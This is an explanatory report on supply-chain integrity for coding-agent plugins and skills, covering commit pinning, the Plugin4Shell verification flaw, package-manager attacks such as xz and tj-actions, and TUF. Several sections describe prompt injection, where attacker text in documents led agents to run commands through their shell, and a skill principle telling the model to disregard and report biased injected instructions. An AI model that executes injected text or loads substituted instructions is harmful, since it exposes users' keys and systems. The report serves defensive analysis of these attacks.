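When an entry has both fields, Claude Code installs the commit in `sha`. According to Anthropic, this works on most git hosts even if someone has deleted the tag, as long as the commit is still in the repository. Some hosts, such as Amazon's CodeCommit, can't deliver a commit by its identifier alone, so the tag or branch has to exist too.

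Claude Code's other source types vary in how firmly they fix the content:

| What the catalogue entry contains | Can the same entry deliver different files later? |
|---|---|
| A git branch | Yes, after any commit |
| A git tag | Yes, if someone moves the tag |
| A git commit | No, provided the agent checks what it received |
| A zip archive's address and SHA-256 digest | No, because Claude Code refuses a file that doesn't match |
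| A zip archive's address only | Yes, if someone replaces the file |
| An npm package with a version range | Yes, when a newer version in the range comes out |
| A folder in the marketplace's own repository | Yes, when someone changes that folder |

The digest and the commit are both optional, so a marketplace can list hundreds of plugins without pinning any of them.

Recording a new commit in the catalogue also doesn't update existing users unless the plugin's version label changes.

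### What stays unpinned

The pin is in the catalogue, which can change because users can't tie a marketplace to a commit. If team-market's maintainers replace the identifier in the example above, everyone who refreshes the catalogue gets the new pin. The pin therefore protects Ana from changes by the plugin's author, but not by the marketplace's maintainers. A company that wants to control the pins has to run its own marketplace.

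A plugin stored in the marketplace's repository has no pin of its own, because its entry contains only a folder path. Its text changes whenever the marketplace's does.

Some plugins also need Node.js packages, which Claude Code installs into the cached copy. Pinning the commit also pins the plugin's list of packages. If that list allows a range of versions, two people who install the same commit a month apart may get different package versions.

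A pin also can't control what a plugin reads over the network. Red Hat (2026) points out that what an MCP server returns can change without a commit or review. Red Hat gives a similar warning about GitHub Actions, shared steps that teams use in automated builds. If a team refers to an action by the branch name `main`, each build runs whatever is on that branch at the time.

### Dependencies that follow the latest version

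Suppose release-tools relies on another team's plugin, key-scanner, to scan for passwords. The catalogue pins release-tools to a reviewed commit, and the release-tools manifest lists key-scanner as a dependency. According to Anthropic's *Constrain plugin dependency versions*, a dependency follows the latest available version by default. The key-scanner team can therefore weaken the scan without anyone changing release-tools or its pin.

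The release-tools author can limit this with a version constraint. `~2.1.0` accepts 2.1.0 and later patches such as 2.1.4, but not 2.2.0. `=2.1.0` accepts only that version, so automatic updates skip newer ones.

Even `=2.1.0` doesn't pin the plugin to particular content, because Claude Code finds the version by its git tag, here `key-scanner--v2.1.0`, and a maintainer can move that tag. To handle this, Anthropic includes part of the commit identifier in the cache folder's name, so the next installation after a move gets a new folder instead of reusing the old files. If Ana installs before the move and Ben after it, both have key-scanner 2.1.0 but with different text.

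Claude Code installs whatever the catalogue entry specifies for dependencies that come from npm or as zip archives, regardless of any version constraint. It checks the version against the constraint when it loads the plugins, and disables release-tools if the version is outside the range.

A version constraint in one plugin also affects other plugins that share the dependency. If release-tools requires exactly key-scanner 2.1.0 and a second plugin accepts any version, both use 2.1.0. If key-scanner 2.1.1 fixes a serious fault, the second plugin won't get the fix while release-tools is installed. If the second plugin requires key-scanner 3 instead, Claude Code won't install it.

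To fix the exact content of key-scanner, the marketplace's maintainers can pin its catalogue entry to a commit. release-tools should then depend on key-scanner without a version constraint, because a constraint makes Claude Code choose by tag and may bypass the commit in the catalogue.

### Plugin4Shell

On 17 September 2026, three researchers at AIR published a flaw they named Plugin4Shell. AIR found that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the commit that a marketplace had pinned without checking that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could deliver different files, and the agent would still report a normal installation at the pinned commit.

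This was an integrity failure. The plugin came from the expected repository, but its files weren't the ones the reviewer had approved. The attacker could be the plugin's author, someone who had stolen the author's account, or a new owner of the repository, as in SkillJacking. The attack could succeed even if the marketplace and the user did everything correctly.

The Next Web describes the fix as a single line of code. After the download, the program checks which commit it has and stops if it isn't the pinned one.

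AIR's headline refers to "millions of agents affected", which seems to count everyone who used the four products. Probably far fewer people could have been attacked. The attacker had to control the repository of a plugin that the victim installed or updated. For every product except Gemini CLI, that repository also had to be hosted outside GitHub, because GitHub's hosting rules block a condition the attack needs.

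AIR also calls the attack "zero-click" because an automatic update could install the attacker's files without any action by the user. This is true where automatic updates are on, but Claude Code leaves them off by default for most marketplaces from outside Anthropic, so many users would have had to start the update themselves.

The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* described an immediate risk to businesses. But four days after the disclosure, there was no known attack, according to the German blog Sakis.Tech's summary of The Register's reporting. Such an attack could be hard to notice because the agent's own record would show the right commit.

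### What the four makers did

AIR found the flaw in May and reported it to all four companies in June. On 27 September, Digital Matters, a technology site, compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages.

| Product | Fix | What the maker has said |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June |
| OpenAI Codex | Version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | OpenAI's changelog lists "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
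| GitHub Copilot | None at disclosure, and none found on 27 September | GitHub replied that its hosting blocks the condition the attack needs |
| Gemini CLI | None, and none planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it is retiring the product and won't patch it |

OpenAI's changelog is the best evidence from outside AIR that the flaw was real, because it describes the missing check. Only AIR has made Anthropic's confirmation public.

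GitHub's reply is correct for plugins hosted on GitHub, but Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. Digital Matters notes that GitHub's reference for Copilot's command-line program describes a pinned installation as immune to branch moves and rewritten history. If AIR is right, Copilot did not make the check needed to keep that promise for plugins on other hosts. Until GitHub adds the check, Copilot users can lower the risk by installing only plugins hosted on GitHub.

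Gemini CLI users don't have that option, because GitHub's hosting rules don't stop the version of the attack that affects them. Google moved consumer users to a successor, Antigravity CLI, in June. Gemini CLI has a published flaw and no fix is coming, so switching is the sensible choice for anyone still using it.

Anthropic fixed Claude Code quickly but didn't mention the fix in the release notes for 2.1.179, which cover changes like dropped connections and scrolling. Leaving it out was defensible in June, because a detailed note could have helped attackers target the three products that were still vulnerable, but that reason was much weaker after AIR published the flaw. The Hacker News reported on 18 September that none of the four companies had issued a security advisory and that the flaw had no CVE number, the public identifier that many companies use to find vulnerable software.

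Most Claude Code users got the fix anyway, because the program normally updates itself. A company that had frozen Claude Code at an older version, perhaps in a container image, kept the flaw and had no public reason to upgrade until September. Such a company needs to check the version of Claude Code as well as the versions of its plugins.

Trent (2026) argues in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that companies should treat a coding agent as untrusted code. For pins, a separate program could compare the installed files with the approved commit, so that a missing check in the agent doesn't go unnoticed.

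### Could a marketplace have fixed it?

AIR's summary calls Plugin4Shell "a flaw no marketplace can fix", but AIR later says, more carefully, that a marketplace "cannot fully close this". AIR reasons that the agent program handles the pin on the user's machine, so a correct identifier in the catalogue is useless if the program doesn't check it. A marketplace could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, but that would exclude hosts the agents officially support and wouldn't protect Gemini CLI users.

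This is convincing for a marketplace that points to other people's repositories, but less so for one that stores the reviewed files itself. Team-market's maintainers could copy release-tools into their own repository after reviewing it, and Claude Code would then install it from there. The plugin's author could no longer change what Ana receives, even if her agent did not check pins. She would depend on the marketplace's maintainers, but she already depends on them to record the right commit.

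The maintainers have to copy every update they want users to have, and if they fall behind, the marketplace distributes stale plugins.

A zip archive with a digest would also have avoided the flaw, because Claude Code checks the archive against the digest. But users of the vulnerable versions couldn't have installed one, because Claude Code has supported archives only since version 2.1.224, well after the version that fixed Plugin4Shell.

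AIR says that companies using its marketplace and its filter for agents weren't affected. AIR sells both products, and nobody outside the firm appears to have tested that claim. If it's true, a marketplace combined with other controls can protect its customers. But a marketplace can't fix the agent, so someone who also installs plugins from a second marketplace remains exposed until they update the agent.

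### What a correct pin costs

A pin holds back every change, including security fixes. Suppose Ana and Ben both use release-tools 1.2.1 with automatic updates on. Ana's marketplace follows the plugin's `main` branch. Ben's pins the plugin to a commit, and a reviewer considers new versions on the first Monday of each month. Each starts one session a day, and an update takes effect in the next session.

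The plugin's team publishes three releases in June:

- Version 1.3.0, on 8 June, accidentally drops the step that asks the user before publishing.
- Version 1.3.1, on 10 June, restores that step.
- Version 1.3.2, on 22 June, is an urgent fix. The team has discovered that the password scan misses a common kind of key, and that it has always done so.

| Date | Ana's agent follows | Ben's agent follows |
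|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 1.2.1 | 1.2.1 |
| 9 June | 1.3.0, doesn't ask before publishing | 1.2.1 |
| 11 June | 1.3.1 | 1.2.1 |
| 23 June | 1.3.2, scan fixed | 1.2.1, scan still misses keys |
| 7 July | 1.3.2 | 1.3.2, after the reviewer moved the pin on 6 July |

Ana's agent follows the bad release for two days, 9 and 10 June, and Ben's never does. After the team publishes the urgent fix, Ana's agent uses the faulty scan for one more day and Ben's uses it for 15 more.

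Who is better off depends on more than the number of days. If 1.3.0 had been malicious, it could have stolen Ana's passwords in one session, and the correction two days later wouldn't have undone the theft. Ben's faulty scan does harm only if someone leaves that kind of key in a package during those 15 days. Pinning therefore helps most against a release that does its damage immediately, while automatic updates help most when the danger is already in the installed version.

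Ben's delay comes mostly from the review schedule. With a monthly review, an urgent fix waits about two weeks on average and five weeks at worst. If the reviewer had moved the pin on 22 June, Ben would have had the fix by 24 June. The reviewer would have needed to know about the fix, so the plugin's team needs a way to announce which releases are urgent.

The reviewer also has to read more than the fix, because going from 1.2.1 to 1.3.2 brings in everything the team changed in three releases. An urgent review is a bad time to study all of it. The team could help by publishing a version 1.2.2 that contains only the corrected scan, but that is extra work, and many free plugin developers won't do it.

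A company could have a program move the pin whenever a new release appears. This would remove most of the delay but also the review, so Ben would get the bad release almost as soon as Ana. The pin would still record which commit the marketplace was offering each day, which would help the company work out who might have received 1.3.0.

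## What package managers learned about old and substituted files

Package managers, the programs that install and update most of the software on a Linux computer, have dealt with old and substituted files for much longer than coding agents have. Like an agent's plugin system, a package manager downloads a list of what's available, picks a version and fetches the files. The files often come from a mirror, a volunteer's or company's copy of the official server.

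*A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) examined ten package managers and found that an attacker who controlled a mirror could harm users of all ten. The paper assumed that the attacker could send any file in reply to a request but didn't have the publisher's signing key.

The researchers easily got their own server listed as an official mirror. They invented a company and an administrator, rented the server for $200 a month, and offered it to five Linux distributions, including Ubuntu and Debian. All five listed it. The researchers served only correct files, and some of the requests came from military and government computers.

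### Four ways to deliver the wrong file

| Failure | What the user's program receives | Can every file have a valid signature? |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary replacement | Content the publisher never released | No, unless the attacker has the key |
| Rollback | A genuine version older than one the program has already seen | Yes |
| Freeze | The same old listing again and again, after the publisher has issued a new one | Yes |
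| Mix and match | Genuine files from different releases that the publisher never offered together | Yes |

Cappos and colleagues called a rollback a "replay attack". In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010), Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues called mix and match "metadata inconsistency".

A publisher signs a file by computing a value from its bytes and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed those bytes. If the release-tools team signed version 1.0 in March, that signature is still valid in June, after version 1.1 has added the password scan, because neither the file's bytes nor the key has changed. University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers* similarly notes that a package manager can confirm that its distribution signed a list of packages, but not that the list is current.

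The choice of which files to sign affects which old versions an attacker can serve. The package managers YUM and urpmi checked signatures only on individual packages, so an attacker could offer any combination of old versions. APT and YaST checked a signature on one top-level listing, which held the digests of the other listings. An attacker then had to copy the server's entire contents from a single past date, which prevents combining versions from different dates but still allows a rollback.

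APT and YaST could have caught the rollback too. Their top-level listings already had a timestamp, but neither program compared it with the last one it had seen. Plugin4Shell was a similar failure, in which the necessary information was available but the program didn't check it.

Rollbacks mostly threatened people installing a package for the first time, because most package managers would not replace an installed version with an older one. Freezes threatened everyone, and none of the ten programs could detect one.

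Debian and Ubuntu partly protected users by sending security fixes from their own server, so a mirror couldn't hide them. But popular tools for finding a faster mirror removed that server from users' settings, and users probably didn't notice that they had lost this protection.

### Separate keys for separate jobs

Comparing timestamps and adding expiry dates would fix most of these problems, provided the publisher's key is safe. In August 2008, someone broke into the Fedora distribution's signing server. Around the same time, an attacker got Red Hat's system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for remote logins. Red Hat believed the key itself hadn't leaked, but it had no secure way to make users' computers stop trusting the signed files.

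Samuel and colleagues therefore designed The Update Framework (TUF), which developers can build into their own update programs. It divides the publisher's authority among four roles with separate keys:

| Role | What it signs | Where its key should be |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that each role may use | Offline |
| Targets | The digest and size of each file | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets listing | Offline |
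| Timestamp | The version number and digest of the current snapshot | Online, so a program can sign a new timestamp often |

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal. A thief who has only that key can keep users on old files for a limited time, but can't give them a malicious file without also stealing the snapshot and targets keys, or the root key. A role can also require several signatures, for example from two of three people, so one stolen key isn't enough.

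The targets role can let other people sign for particular files. In a prototype for PyPI, the Python package index, Samuel and colleagues gave each of more than 8,000 libraries its own role, so developers could sign new versions only of their own libraries. The snapshot file grew to 1.5 megabytes, which compressed to 460 kilobytes, about the size of the unsigned listing that the existing installer downloaded.

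### How a client rejects an old listing

Each TUF listing has an expiry date and a version number that rises with every change. According to The Update Framework's specification, the client (the program on the user's machine) first updates its list of trusted keys. It then works down from the timestamp to the file:

1. It downloads the timestamp and rejects it if the signature is wrong, the version number is lower than the last one it accepted, or the expiry date has passed.
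2. It downloads the snapshot and checks that it's the one the timestamp names. It also checks the snapshot's signature and expiry date, and rejects it if any targets listing has a lower number than before or has disappeared.
3. It downloads the targets listing and checks it against the snapshot in the same way.
4. It downloads the file and compares its digest with the one in the targets listing.

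Suppose team-market used TUF and every morning signed a new timestamp that was valid for three days. Timestamp 41 is from 1 June, 42 is from 2 June, and so on. An attacker takes over the server on 3 June but has none of the keys.

| Date | What the server sends | What Ana's client does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Timestamp 42, expires 5 June | Accepts it and installs release-tools 1.1 |
| 3 June | Timestamp 41, expires 4 June | Rejects it because 41 is lower than 42 |
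| 4 June | Timestamp 42 again | Finds nothing new and reports no error |
| 7 June | Timestamp 43, expired 6 June | Rejects it because it has expired |
| 8 June | Timestamp 48, with an older snapshot than the one it names | Rejects the snapshot because its digest doesn't match |

The attack succeeds on 4 June. The team may have released an urgent fix that morning, and Ana's client can't yet detect that the server is withholding it. The expiry date only limits how long the attack can last.

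Chloe installs the client on 3 June, and her client would accept timestamp 41 because it has no earlier number to compare with. Ana's client should keep comparing new timestamps with 42 even after timestamp 42 expires. VMware describes a test of this in TUF's reference implementation.

TUF doesn't decide what the agent program does after a rejection. Presumably it would keep the installed copy and show a warning.

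These checks would also help when nobody is attacking. If a private marketplace's catalogue had an expiry date, Claude Code could warn the user when that date passed without a successful refresh.

The drawback is that someone has to keep signing, and if team-market's signing program broke down for four days, every client would refuse updates. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this regular signing "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because it addresses a "pretty narrow threat model". The objection is fair for a small marketplace, although a longer validity period would make breakdowns less disruptive.

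The client also has to implement the checks correctly. According to Vulners' *GHSA-66X3-6CW3-V5GJ*, the go-tuf library got the rollback check wrong for every role except root, so an attacker could still install old versions.

Developers continue to adopt TUF. Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1*, for example, uses version 1.0.36 of the specification to deliver the project's tools.

### event-stream: a new maintainer

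TUF protects files on their way from the publisher to the user, but it doesn't protect users from a malicious publisher. The JavaScript package event-stream had about two million downloads a week in 2018, according to *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* by Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues. CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* describes how a new contributor made useful changes, won the original author's trust and received ownership of the package.

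On 9 September 2018, the new maintainer added a dependency called flatmap-stream, which carried the attack. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) says npm's security team learned of it on 26 November, 78 days later. The malicious code targeted Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, and did nothing on most developers' machines, which probably helped it stay hidden. Copay confirmed that it had shipped the code to its own users.

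A signature wouldn't have revealed this failure of provenance, because the new maintainer was authorized to publish. Users needed to know that the package had a new maintainer, just as they need to know when a stranger takes over a skill's repository.

### xz: an archive that differed from the source

xz is a compression program that many Linux systems include. In March 2024, Andres Freund investigated why remote logins had become slow on a test system and found a backdoor. As Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, part of it was only in the release archives, the packed files that distributions download to build the program. Other parts were in the public repository, disguised as test data. The project's original maintainer confirms on Tukaani (2024) that the code that triggered the backdoor was never in the repository.

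A reviewer who read the whole repository would therefore have missed the trigger. The archives had valid signatures from a co-maintainer who used the name Jia Tan. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* shows that Jia Tan had joined the project's GitHub organization in October 2022, well over a year earlier.

Users assumed the archive contained the reviewed source, but it didn't, so this was an integrity failure as well as a betrayal by a maintainer. Freund found the backdoor early, which limited the damage. The few distributions that had included the affected versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, had mostly done so in pre-release systems. The project published clean releases in May.

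### tj-actions: old version names, new code

tj-actions/changed-files is a shared step for automated builds on GitHub. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, an attacker moved the tags v1 through v45.0.7 to a single malicious commit on 14 and 15 March 2025. A team that had used v35 for years without changing anything would have run the new code at its next build.

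The malicious code exposed passwords and keys in the build logs. OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025) reports over 23,000 affected repositories, though probably not all of them ran a build in those two days and leaked something. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, told organizations to find every project that used the step between 12 March and midday on 15 March, and to check public logs for exposed keys.

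Integrity failed here because users treated a version name as if it identified the content. A build pinned to an earlier commit instead of a tag would have kept running the old code. Version constraints between Claude Code plugins have the same weakness because they also rely on tags.

### What the newer defences do

A lock file records the exact version of every package a project uses, usually with a digest, so the next installation gets the same files. This protects the files' integrity but doesn't keep them up to date. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found lock files in more than 90% of mainstream npm projects. It also describes a dispute about fixing versions. One cited study found that fixing versions isn't enough to stop supply chain attacks, and another found that projects that accept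 newer versions have fewer outdated and vulnerable dependencies.

Sigstore addresses provenance by letting publishers sign with an online identity, such as an account or an automated build job, so they don't have to guard a private key for years. It also records each signature in a public log. npm and PyPI accept records signed this way but don't require them. Like the signing schemes made for skills, Sigstore can confirm who signed a file but not whether the signer is honest.

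SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for recording which source and build process produced a package. Version 1.0 (2023) covered only the build, and version 1.2 (late 2025) added rules for how a project controls changes to its source. A distribution that had required such a record for xz could have rejected an archive assembled by hand.

Some installers can also ignore releases younger than a set age, which gives other people time to find malware. The JavaScript installer pnpm added this setting in September 2025, and npm has since added one. Users deliberately accept a slightly old version, so urgent fixes need an exception.

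None of the four would have stopped all three incidents:

| Defence | event-stream | xz | tj-actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file or commit pin | Only until the project updated | Only until the distribution updated | Yes, for builds pinned to an earlier commit |
| Sigstore | No, the new maintainer could have signed | No, the co-maintainer could have signed | Only if builds had checked for a signature |
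| SLSA | Perhaps, because the dependency's code on GitHub looked harmless | Probably, if distributions had required it | Only if builds had checked for a record |
| One-week wait | No, the attack went unnoticed for longer | No, for the same reason | Only if the wait began when the tag moved |

A waiting period protects users only if someone finds the problem during the wait. A one-day wait would have protected users from the Paperclip attacker's two PyPI packages, but not from the same attacker's skills, which stayed up for weeks. Until more people examine skills, a marketplace would need a much longer wait to protect users equally well.

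### A test of the comparison on 48,682 skills

Li, Guo and colleagues tested how well older ideas about package security fit skills. They collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and looked for mistakes by honest authors. They scanned the skills automatically, read all 3,428 cases flagged by their four main detectors, and tested some of the flaws in a sandbox and with a live agent. The attacker in these tests could change a document or web page that the agent read while using the skill, but not the skill itself.

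They distinguish five exposure points. The first two also exist in ordinary packages, and the other three arise because a model reads text and issues commands.

| Exposure point | What they found |
|---|---|
| A dependency with a known vulnerability | 1,555 skills, of which 47 let the agent's input reach the vulnerable function |
| A flaw in the skill's own scripts | 315 confirmed skills |
| A risky install command in SKILL.md | About 910 skills, compared with about 40 that have one in a separate installer |
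| A password or key that the skill prints, which puts it into the conversation | 22 confirmed skills and perhaps 125 more |
| The agent's own shell, the program that interprets its commands | Ran most of the attacks that succeeded in the live test |

The 1,555 skills are about half of those whose dependencies the scanner could resolve to exact versions. In npm, most vulnerabilities become public after a project has started using the package. But 78.3% of the vulnerable skills had at least one vulnerability that was already public when the author published the skill, typically for almost two years. The share is 57.1% if we count only versions that authors pinned themselves. This figure is safer because it excludes versions the scanner had to choose.

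Copying explains many of the old Python package versions. Five authors included a full list of the packages on a computer, and these lists account for 86% of the vulnerable exact pins. One author put the same 127-line list in 40 skills. The pins kept the content fixed, as intended, but the content was out of date from the start.

When the researchers checked again six months later, authors had fixed only 1.7% of the vulnerabilities, although 55% of the affected skills had a new version. A recent version number therefore doesn't show that the author has updated what's inside.

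Few of these vulnerabilities mattered in practice. In the sandbox, none of 14 dependency vulnerabilities could be exploited, but 21 of 22 flaws in skills' own scripts could. A marketplace that ranked skills by their number of known vulnerabilities would mostly push authors to fix flaws that attackers can't reach.

For the live test, the researchers sampled 200 skills that their scanner had flagged for flawed scripts. The agent ran the attacker's command when tested with 97 of them, but the command ran through a flaw in the skill itself in only 10 cases. In nearly all of the other 87, the agent copied the attacker's text into a command line, and its shell ran that text before the skill started.

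When the researchers reran the 97 cases with a tool that passes text to a program without a shell, the attack worked in 10, compared with 92 when they repeated the original setup. So changing the agent program prevented most of the attacks, even though the skills stayed the same. The agent used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, so the attack's success rate may be quite different against current agents. But any agent that puts outside text into shell commands still has the underlying weakness.

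### Which lessons carry over to skills

The checks against rollback, freezing and mixing apply to agent instructions almost unchanged, because they don't depend on what a file contains. TUF's specification calls it "irrelevant" whether the files are packages, single text files or programs. A marketplace could already sign a listing of its SKILL.md files, and a loader could reject an old listing as Ana's client does.

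Mix and match can also happen in an agent after a secure download, as when a reloaded Claude Code plugin combines new instructions with old monitors. The loader has to prevent this, because TUF only makes sure that the downloaded files belong together.

The xz backdoor showed why people should check installed software against its reviewed source. This check is easier for skills than for compiled software. Distributions have to compile xz before users can run it, so comparing the finished program with its source takes work. A SKILL.md file usually reaches the user as its author wrote it, so a program can compare the installed text with the reviewed text byte by byte.

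Vulnerability lists work poorly for skills. They match a package's name and version with a known fault, but the skill format doesn't require a version. If publish-package drops its password scan, a dependency scanner won't report it because no dependency has changed. Scanning only the executable parts also misses the risky install commands that 910 skills have in SKILL.md. In an ordinary package, such a command does nothing until a person types it, but an agent reads it whenever it uses the skill and may run it.

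Package managers also rely on a publisher's reputation more than a skills marketplace can. Jiang and colleagues describe ClawHavoc, a campaign that put nearly 1,200 malicious skills on a major marketplace. The attackers published new skills and didn't need to replace anyone's files, so TUF's checks for substituted and outdated files would not have blocked them.

Two users with identical copies of a skill can get different behaviour if their agents use different models. In Li, Guo and colleagues' pilot tests, GPT-4o refused inserted text that was recognizably code, even when the attacker's document explicitly told it to pass the text on, but such instructions often worked on GPT-4o mini. A matching digest shows only that a skill's text is unchanged, so a team that changes models has to test the skill again.

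## Instructions that tell the agent to verify the file it is reading

The skill format has no field for a digest, and agent programs generally give a SKILL.md file to the model without checking it against anything. Some authors therefore add a self-verification instruction to the skill itself, which tells the agent to check the file's version, digest or origin. An author can add one in a few minutes, without waiting for an agent maker or a marketplace to change its software. These checks can catch accidents, but they are a weak defence against anyone who can rewrite the file, because that person can rewrite the check too.

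### A version note compared with a number online

In April 2026, Joost de Valk, a web developer, described updating one of his skills and realizing that his other computers had no way to detect that their copies were old. Most of his skills put one of his articles into practice, such as his guide to search optimization for sites built with Astro, a web framework. When his opinion changes, he updates the article and the skill together, so people with an old copy follow advice he no longer gives.

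His original solution, which he recounts on joost.blog, had four parts:

1. Each SKILL.md had a version number in its frontmatter.
2. One file in the repository listed the current version of every skill.
3. A paragraph in each SKILL.md directed the agent to compare the two numbers whenever it used the skill, and to offer an update if they differed.
4. An automated test kept the numbers in the skills and in the list the same.

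If the release-tools team did this with publish-package, Ana's agent would load version 1.0, read the paragraph, fetch the list, find version 1.1 and ask her whether to update. The check would use the version line in SKILL.md, which Claude Code itself ignores.

But the agent finds the new version only after it has read the old one. It then has to reload the skill in the middle of Ana's release, and the old text probably stays in the conversation beside the new. De Valk reports that the pattern worked but that nobody wanted these interruptions. The check also used tokens every time the skill ran, even when nothing had changed.

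The check misses an update if the author forgets to raise the version number. It also can't help anyone whose copy is older than the check. If the team first added the check in version 1.1, Ana's copy of 1.0 doesn't contain it, so her agent never looks for an update.

### What replaced the version note

De Valk wrote that Claude Code gave skill authors no way to move the check out of the skills. Readers corrected him on LinkedIn. Felix Arntz mentioned skills.sh, whose installer has a command for updating a single skill. Dovid Levine suggested running the check from a startup hook, a command that Claude Code runs at the start of each session.

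De Valk then removed all the update instructions from his skills. For people who want automatic updates, he now recommends a hook that runs the installer's update command before the session loads any skills. The check runs outside the model's context, so it uses no tokens and doesn't depend on the model carrying it out.

De Valk's version of the hook installs whatever is on the repository's main branch without asking, whereas the old paragraph let the user refuse an update. It also discards error messages, so a user whose download fails keeps the old copy and gets no warning. Installing updates automatically is reasonable for de Valk's own skills on his own computers. But the command updates all the skills that the user installed with that tool, so someone with skills from ten strangers lets all ten change the agent's instructions at the start of every session.

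The company Every puts the version check for its compound-engineering plugin in a separate skill. In the copy on Open Skill Index, *Compound-engineering-plugin ce-update*, commands look up the latest release and the cached version folders before the model reads the skill's text, so the model only has to compare the results. If they differ, the agent deletes the cached copies and asks the user to refresh the marketplace and restart. If the lookup fails, the agent reports the failure.

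That skill also treats more than one cached folder as a sign that the plugin is out of date or damaged. Claude Code normally keeps the old version's folder for a while after an update, so someone who has just updated successfully could get a false alarm.

### A manifest of digests

A version number can't reveal a missing or altered file. To make such changes detectable, an author can include a manifest, which lists every file in the skill's folder with its digest. The skill-provenance skill creates and checks these manifests. In *Your AI Agent Skills Have a Version Control Problem*, its developer, snapsynapse, describes refining a skill over five sessions, uploading it to a new conversation and not knowing whether the copy was yesterday's or Tuesday's.

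According to the skill's text on ClawHub's *Skill Provenance*, the agent does the following at the start of a session:

1. It reads the manifest.
2. It reports any listed file that is missing.
3. It compares each file's digest with the recorded one and reports any difference.
4. It reads a changelog of recent versions.
5. It looks for files that seem out of date and asks the user about them.

At the end of the session, the agent records the new versions and digests. If two files list different versions, the agent has to ask the user which to trust.

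Step 5 uses only records in the folder. It can show that the author changed a skill without updating its test cases, but it can't show that the author recently published a newer version unless someone has recorded that version in the manifest or looks it up.

The agent also needs a program to compute the digests. SHA-256 puts every 64 bytes of a file through 64 rounds of arithmetic, and a language model can't reliably compute the result by generating text. snapsynapse supplies a script and suggests that users run it before uploading a skill. The script reports whether all the digests match, some differ, or the manifest is missing. A person or a build server can run it without a model.

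Some copies have different digests even though nobody has tampered with them. According to ClawHub's copy of the skill, Codex and Gemini CLI accept only a name and a description in the frontmatter, so an author who keeps a version number there has to remove it for those products and compute new digests.

skill-provenance is a separate skill that checks other skills. An attacker who changes publish-package therefore doesn't automatically change the instructions for checking it, but can still change its manifest. The project's README, snapsynapse's *Skill Provenance*, is clear about this limit. The manifest has no signature and doesn't stop someone from changing both a file and its recorded digest. snapsynapse calls it "a verification tool, not a trust anchor".

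An honest user can also erase the evidence of a change. ClawHub's scanner passed the skill on 10 May, but ClawHub's *Skill Provenance* (2026) notes that the script has an option to recompute the digests and overwrite the manifest. Authors need this option after a deliberate edit, but anyone who uses it to clear a warning without investigating approves the altered file. ClawHub recommends keeping a backup and reviewing what the script changed.

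### Why a file can't contain its own digest

Putting the digest in SKILL.md itself would be simpler, but adding it changes the file and therefore the digest. Suppose the digest of publish-package is 6c1d. When the author adds a line containing 6c1d, the digest changes, perhaps to b27e. Replacing 6c1d with b27e changes the digest again.

The author would need a value that is still the file's digest once it is in the file. If we treat SHA-256 as a random function, there is about a 63% chance that such a value exists for a given text. But the only known way to find one is to try values, and there are about 10^77 of them.

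The usual workaround is to leave the digest out of its own calculation. The author puts a fixed placeholder on the digest line, computes the digest of that text, and then replaces the placeholder with the result. Whoever checks the file later puts the placeholder back before computing the digest:

| Step | Value on the digest line | Digest of the whole file |
|---|---|---|
| The author prepares the file | Placeholder | 6c1d |
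| The author publishes it | 6c1d | b27e |
| A program checks it | Placeholder again | 6c1d, which matches the published value |

Semantica's *skills* (2026) documents the company's command-line tool, which installs its skills for several agents and writes a digest into each SKILL.md. Before the tool updates or removes a skill, it recomputes the digest. If the user has edited the file, the tool leaves it alone unless the user forces the change. This avoids the problem with Rajiv Pant's installer, which detected local improvements and then overwrote them.

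The documentation describes a matching digest as proof that the file is exactly what the installer wrote, but this is true only if nobody has recomputed the digest. The method is public and needs no secret key, so anyone can edit the file and replace the digest with one that matches. This would be a serious fault in a tool meant to stop attackers, but it isn't in Semantica's tool, which is meant to protect users' edits.

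Moving the digest to a manifest doesn't solve the problem, because the manifest can't contain its own digest. The last file in the chain always needs an outside check. snapsynapse leaves the manifest out of the manifest's own list and, according to ClawHub, suggests checking it through git or the package that contains it.

### Text that directs the model to resist tampering

An author can also ask the model to judge the instructions it reads. *The Skill Ceiling* (Phan, 2026) describes four protections for a skill that assesses a person's English and produces a document to show to employers or universities. Phan worried that someone could alter the skill to put biased material into a document these readers would trust.

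| Protection | What has to happen for it to work |
|---|---|
| A manifest with a digest of every file | A person or program compares the digests |
| A digest of SKILL.md in the licence file, which the skill directs the agent to read | The model follows the directions in both files |
| A principle that the model should disregard and report any instructions that push towards biased content | The model recognizes such instructions and gives the principle priority |
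| The author's name in SKILL.md, so that changing it changes the digest | A person or program compares the digests |

The principle about biased content could still help after an attacker has removed all the digests. But it is another sentence in the same file, so a model may give it no more weight than the sentence the attacker added. Phan thinks the principle might have more authority because it is among the skill's main principles, but acknowledges that nobody has tested this.

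Phan disguised the licence check as a routine step so that someone who copied and altered the skill would overlook it. Phan then described the check publicly, which presumably ended its usefulness for that skill. The disguise also seems to conflict with Phan's own rule that people should be able to read all of a skill's instructions. The words are readable, but their purpose isn't obvious, and a careful reviewer might reasonably mistake them for something malicious.

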